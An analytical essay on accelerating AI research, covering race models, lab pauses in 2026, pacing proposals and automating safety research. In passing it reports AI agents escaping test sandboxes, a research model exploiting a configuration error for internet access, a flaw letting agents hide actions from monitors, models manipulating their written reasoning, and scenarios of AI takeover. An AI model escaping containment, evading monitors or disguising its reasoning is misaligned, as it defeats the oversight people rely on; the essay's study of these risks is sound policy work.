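At today's pace, the defence is ready five years before the self-spreading threat. With faster research, it is ready four years after the threat, even though the threat is no worse and the defence is no harder to build. This danger comes almost entirely from speeding up research without speeding up everything else.

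The example also shows that physical limits give society time only when they slow the threat at least as much as the defence. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In the last row of the table, physical limits protect people because the threat also has to wait for factories. In the row above, only the defence faces a physical limit, so it arrives late.

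Another reply is that AI will automate defence too. This is most convincing for computer security, where attackers and defenders both work with software and AI can speed up their work. Even there, Chan and colleagues note that human organisations' procedures can slow defenders down. A company may know how to fix a weakness but still take weeks to install the fix on every machine.

In biology, the best use of automated defence may be to finish the slow parts before anyone needs them. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab will use AI to help discover medicines and vaccines, and will work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA and a start-up's model that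 its makers say can identify pathogens engineered with AI. In the invented example, a country that had already completed the five years of building would have its defence ready after one year of fast research, a year before the threat. But this would work only for equipment useful against many threats, such as vaccine factories that can switch products, because nobody can build a specific defence before knowing the threat.

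The order of discoveries also depends on what people ask AI to do. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to do advanced biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. But AI could also far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society a warning and some time to respond.

### A short lead that becomes decisive

Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only as long as none of them can vastly out-think and outperform the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that a very fast acceleration could end this balance. They say a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. That possibility gives rivals a reason to hurry, or even to attack first.

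The argument depends on how much progress the leader can make during its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open AI models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leader's research suddenly became ten times as fast, it would make 40 months' worth of progress at today's pace before a rival four months behind reached the point where the acceleration began. If the rival then accelerated in the same way, it would still be four months behind, but that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

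Turning a lead in knowledge into power takes time. A state with designs for much better aircraft would still have to build them, and meanwhile its rivals could steal the designs or develop their own. A lead of four months is therefore most dangerous in fields where a discovery can have an effect almost immediately, such as finding weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. Dominance would be harder for a company to achieve, because it has no army and depends on a government for legal protection and often electricity. But companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else has them. Chan and colleagues suggest that a group with secret or privileged access could threaten existing institutions, for example by using AI to persuade key decision-makers.

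They also describe a slower route to the same result. Someone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. If AI did their work, fewer people would have to agree. This danger would exist even if automation took decades, whereas the danger of a short lead becoming decisive comes mainly from speed.

During a rapid acceleration, even a few months' lead could contain years of progress. The usual reply is that no one stays ahead for long, because rivals hire each other's staff, rediscover each other's methods and download open models. This is a good reply if progress is steady, but it is weaker if progress accelerates rapidly. Chan and colleagues add that advances in fields that favour the defender could make relations between states more stable. For example, a lead in protecting one's own computers threatens other countries much less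 than a lead in attacking theirs.

Spreading capabilities also makes misuse harder to prevent. If open models are only four months behind, a safeguard at the leading companies keeps a dangerous ability out of general reach for about four months. Giving vetted laboratories and several governments early access would be a compromise. It would strengthen defenders and prevent a monopoly without making the capabilities available to everyone. But whoever chose the laboratories and governments would also hold a good deal of power.

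## Racing, slowing down and automating safety research

A developer that expects PASTA has a reason to hurry, even if it takes the dangers seriously, because automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Each developer can save time by cutting back on safety tests, secure data centres and human checks.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

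A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than taking risks. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level.

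If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%, but 1% of its wins would end in disaster, so it would gain nothing.

Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0.5, and its rival could overtake it by cutting safety to just below 0.7. The leader has to cut safety too, which tempts the rival to cut further. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon all precautions to tie. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%.

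If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With *n* teams, a team with capability *c* sets its safety at *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is half its capability, and the chance of disaster is 33%. The table gives results from the same formulas for other cases.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
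|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and teams that know they are close cut safety to get ahead of each other. The race is never more dangerous when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than when they know more. With low enmity and a low μ, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

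These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. In the model, there is no government and precautions only slow a team down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety to be effective at all. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this, since it lost weeks of training to escapes by its agents. But Cotra argued in 2022 that basic training could make a model well behaved enough to sell without removing the danger that it would later seize control. Customers' demand for safety therefore wouldn't necessarily protect against the worst outcomes.

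### The deployment problem

In the model, a team can only choose how much safety to give up. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, asked what else a careful developer could do. His "deployment problem" is the one faced by a developer on the verge of building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. The developer could cause a global catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful developer could cause one instead. Even a developer whose own system is safe has to decide what to do about systems built by others.

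Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers and governments would together be strong enough to stop incautious ones from deploying dangerous systems, or at least to limit the damage. He suggested that they could:

- put much more work into making AI safe than the market rewards;
- build tests that reveal how dangerous a system is, and show others the results;
- make deals with rivals, or even merge, so that nobody has to rush;
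- share safety methods widely while guarding the files that would let a thief run the system;
- support government monitoring of dangerous projects, backed if necessary by sanctions or force;
- deploy AI quickly once it is safe, to help defend against systems that aren't.

Companies have little commercial reason to do most of this, and deals between rivals could break competition law. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers would have to make the extra effort. If each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of making it, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35%.

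The plan also depends on developers judging themselves fairly. Karnofsky acknowledged that a company could easily convince itself that it should go ahead because its systems were safer than everyone else's. If every company reasons this way, they will all race, each believing that it is being cautious.

Cotra's 2022 scenario describes what might happen if nobody slowed down. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex that can do research in many sciences, then runs many copies of it. The copies produce decades' worth of innovation in months, and people soon lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra argued that an AI takeover would be more likely than not if companies raced forward, this kind of training kept working at larger scales, and the companies took only basic precautions against a takeover.

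Cotra adopted the racing assumption to explore its consequences, without claiming that it was true. But she was less optimistic than many safety researchers that companies would pause when their systems became dangerous. She expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep developing more advanced AI, and everyone else to feel pressure to develop it first.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky in July 2025, says Karnofsky strongly rejects that description. The disagreement matters for policy because a trustworthy agreement might be enough if every developer wanted to slow down, but if some want to race, someone would have to make them stop.

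### The case for speed

Delaying PASTA would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Suppose PASTA's medicines would save a million lives a year, so a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000.

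A delay might not meet even this low threshold. If one country stopped and a less careful one carried on, the chance of catastrophe might not fall at all. Competition with rivals is therefore a stronger argument for speed than cures alone. The White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China, as Kaitlyn Huamani and Kelvin Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* for the Associated Press.

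A related argument is that people will need advanced AI to defend themselves against other advanced AI. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn found the defence argument circular, since its answer to powerful AI seems to be more powerful AI. Pachocki's two positions can be consistent if a company uses its existing models for defence while it holds back the next ones, but they conflict if only the next model would be good enough.

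Some people are attracted to PASTA because they want faster progress in general. The progress movement campaigns for more housing, research spending and immigration, and for fewer regulations. *PASTA and Progress* speculates that these changes together might raise US growth to 2.5% or perhaps 4%, whereas PASTA could overcome both a shrinking population and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the paper doesn't recommend building PASTA, because the bet "may be a suicide mission", and suggests working on AI safety and policy instead. Someone can therefore accept all of Karnofsky's argument about growth and still want PASTA to arrive later.

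### What happened when companies slowed down

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the race model, in which the leader takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

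From July onwards, though, both leading companies did hold back some of their work.

| Period | Company | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research, partly under stronger controls |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests by teams of AI agents |
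| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

OpenAI first paused training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found.

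Anthropic's delay was different because no incident caused it. Amodei said the company wanted a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

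These pauses are evidence that competition does not make every slowdown impossible. Companies with strong commercial reasons to continue did stop, and Anthropic stopped in the month of its record stock market flotation. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Outsiders could only partly check those decisions. During a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

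We also can't tell from the pauses what would happen if a company fell behind because it had stopped. Six weeks is well under half of the four months that the best open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

### From pausing to pacing

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay with a three-step plan. The news agency ANI listed the steps as embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period.

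An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" used the same language. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, one of Chan's co-authors, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless someone can turn the engine off. He thought almost everyone who signed wanted better medicine and science but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator quoted there had no idea how to pace AI development or how to measure the speed limit.

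The proposals became more specific on 30 November. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, and suggested that governments could have the power to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

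The 60-to-90-day rule would limit how fast an intelligence explosion could go. Ord showed that progress can run away to infinity only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero, and the rule would keep that time to at least two or three months. It would still allow four to six generations a year. If each were twice as good as the last, AI could improve roughly sixteenfold every year even with 90-day pauses.

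A company could also avoid the rule by repeatedly improving one model through further training and never calling the result new, so lawmakers would have to define a new model by what it can do. OpenAI's limits have a similar difficulty, because there is no agreed scale for how much smarter than a person a system is. The waiting period seems easier to enforce than those limits, since inspectors can check how many days have passed.

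There were no new laws by the end of November. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would be affordable for giants but not for start-ups. He argued that large companies can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. This is a fair objection to rules for every model, but it has less force against rules that apply only above a high threshold of capability. Such rules would leave out small models, but some of those are dangerous too.

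The United States does have a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they later agreed. Each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. These steps could make the companies more careful, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

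### Where the computing power went

Even a company that restricts itself may not slow down much, as data OpenAI published in September show. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips used for training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

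These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the change. Out of every 100 GPUs, Astra-class models lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by only about 2%.

The restriction was meant to contain Astra, and there is no evidence in the figures that it failed to. Judging by these figures, though, a rule covering one model would be a weak way to slow a whole company. The effect on progress could be larger than 2%, because training on less capable models may contribute less to the next advance. The data cover only one week at one company.

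A broader restriction had more effect. In July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on, the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. Anthropic's delay falls between the two cases. Amodei expected that smaller projects that were still running would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

A government that wanted to slow AI research would therefore have to limit a company's total computing power or control how the company used chips freed by a restriction. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and said that discussions about pace should cover how companies can best use the freed computing power. One possible use is safety research.

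### Automating safety research first

Many people who want to automate AI research also hope to automate safety research. If AI can do the work of thousands of researchers, a company could use it to find ways to control more capable systems before building them. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for pursuing automated research, though it admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself while keeping to human intentions. Karnofsky proposed starting with limited systems that lack ambitious aims and using them to make their successors safer.

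There is some evidence that AI can contribute to safety research. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, without human help, found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts had. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated safety research had mitigated ten target failures in AI models. For seven of the failures, they compared the automated approach with the ideas of 28 human researchers.

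Ten failures are a much broader test than one problem, and a comparison with people is more informative than a success rate alone. But the researchers chose the failures in advance, so they already knew what to look for. The most worrying failure would be one that nobody has noticed, such as a system that behaves well only while people can correct it.

Safety results can be harder to verify than improvements in capability. If a new training method is supposed to make a model better at programming, researchers can test it by running the programs the model writes. If the method is supposed to make a model honest, good behaviour in tests may mean that the model has become honest or that it has learned to hide its dishonesty. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to know how people will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen how they behave without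 it.

Automation could also speed up capability research more than safety research if safety results take longer to check. Suppose a capability result and a safety result each take 20 days to produce, but people need one day to check the capability result and ten days to check the safety result. If AI produced both instantly, capability research would become 21 times as fast and safety research only three times as fast. Assigning more AI researchers to safety wouldn't help, because they would only lengthen the queue for checking.

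AI could also do the checking, but people would then have to trust its checks. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. One common method of oversight is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Pachocki warned that this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

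Computer security is a more promising area for automation. Each time OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, the escape proved that a weakness existed, and engineers could fix it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is less conclusive than an escape, because a failed search can't prove that no route exists. Automated safety research is therefore likely to advance faster at finding flaws than at proving that none remain.

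Companies should still try to automate safety research, because the alternative is to rely on a few thousand people to check systems that improve ever faster. But automating it would work best alongside a slowdown. Without one, a company could have a long list of proposed safety methods and no time to find out which work before it trains the next model.

### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before AI progress accelerates, since it could then outpace normal lawmaking. They want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer and limit it, and help society adapt.

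To monitor AI companies, governments would need standard reports on how much AI research is automated, how companies supervise the systems that do it, and what goes wrong. Companies use these systems internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at release would come too late. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. US nuclear and banking regulators already have comparable arrangements. Governments would also have to pay for people with the skills to oversee this research, and decide which companies are advanced enough to need oversight.

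The race model suggests that companies might cut precautions if they learned from the reports exactly how close their rivals were. Confidential reports to regulators would avoid this but would leave voters unable to judge the danger. OpenAI also wants companies to track their progress publicly. A sensible compromise would be to publish incidents and safety methods but keep detailed measures of capability confidential for a time. Companies already know a good deal about each other from public tests, so reporting may add little risk.

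Steering and limiting AI development would require legal powers. Governments could allow further development only with adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They would need agreements with data centre operators on how to halt particular kinds of work, and could require companies to run any risky evaluations on networks with no outside connection. Tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power could direct more research towards safety and neglected diseases.

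International agreements would also need a way to verify that nobody was cheating, and Chan and colleagues call for work on such tools now. In the meantime, countries could share information about incidents, rehearse a crisis in war games and make clear how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded its automated research. These measures would make a surprise less likely, and countries that could detect cheating would have less reason to cheat first, though the temptation to race would remain.

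Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. This applies particularly to rules that let officials decide case by case which companies may continue. Published thresholds and independent courts would reduce the danger, though they would also make the rules slower to change.

Institutions would need to respond faster to adapt to PASTA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Chan and colleagues suggest adopting AI safely in government work and writing emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. They also want legal limits on how officials use AI, citizens' access to systems that can help them contest unlawful decisions, and better medical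 defences against biological attacks. Governments could begin most of this before deciding whether to race or slow down.
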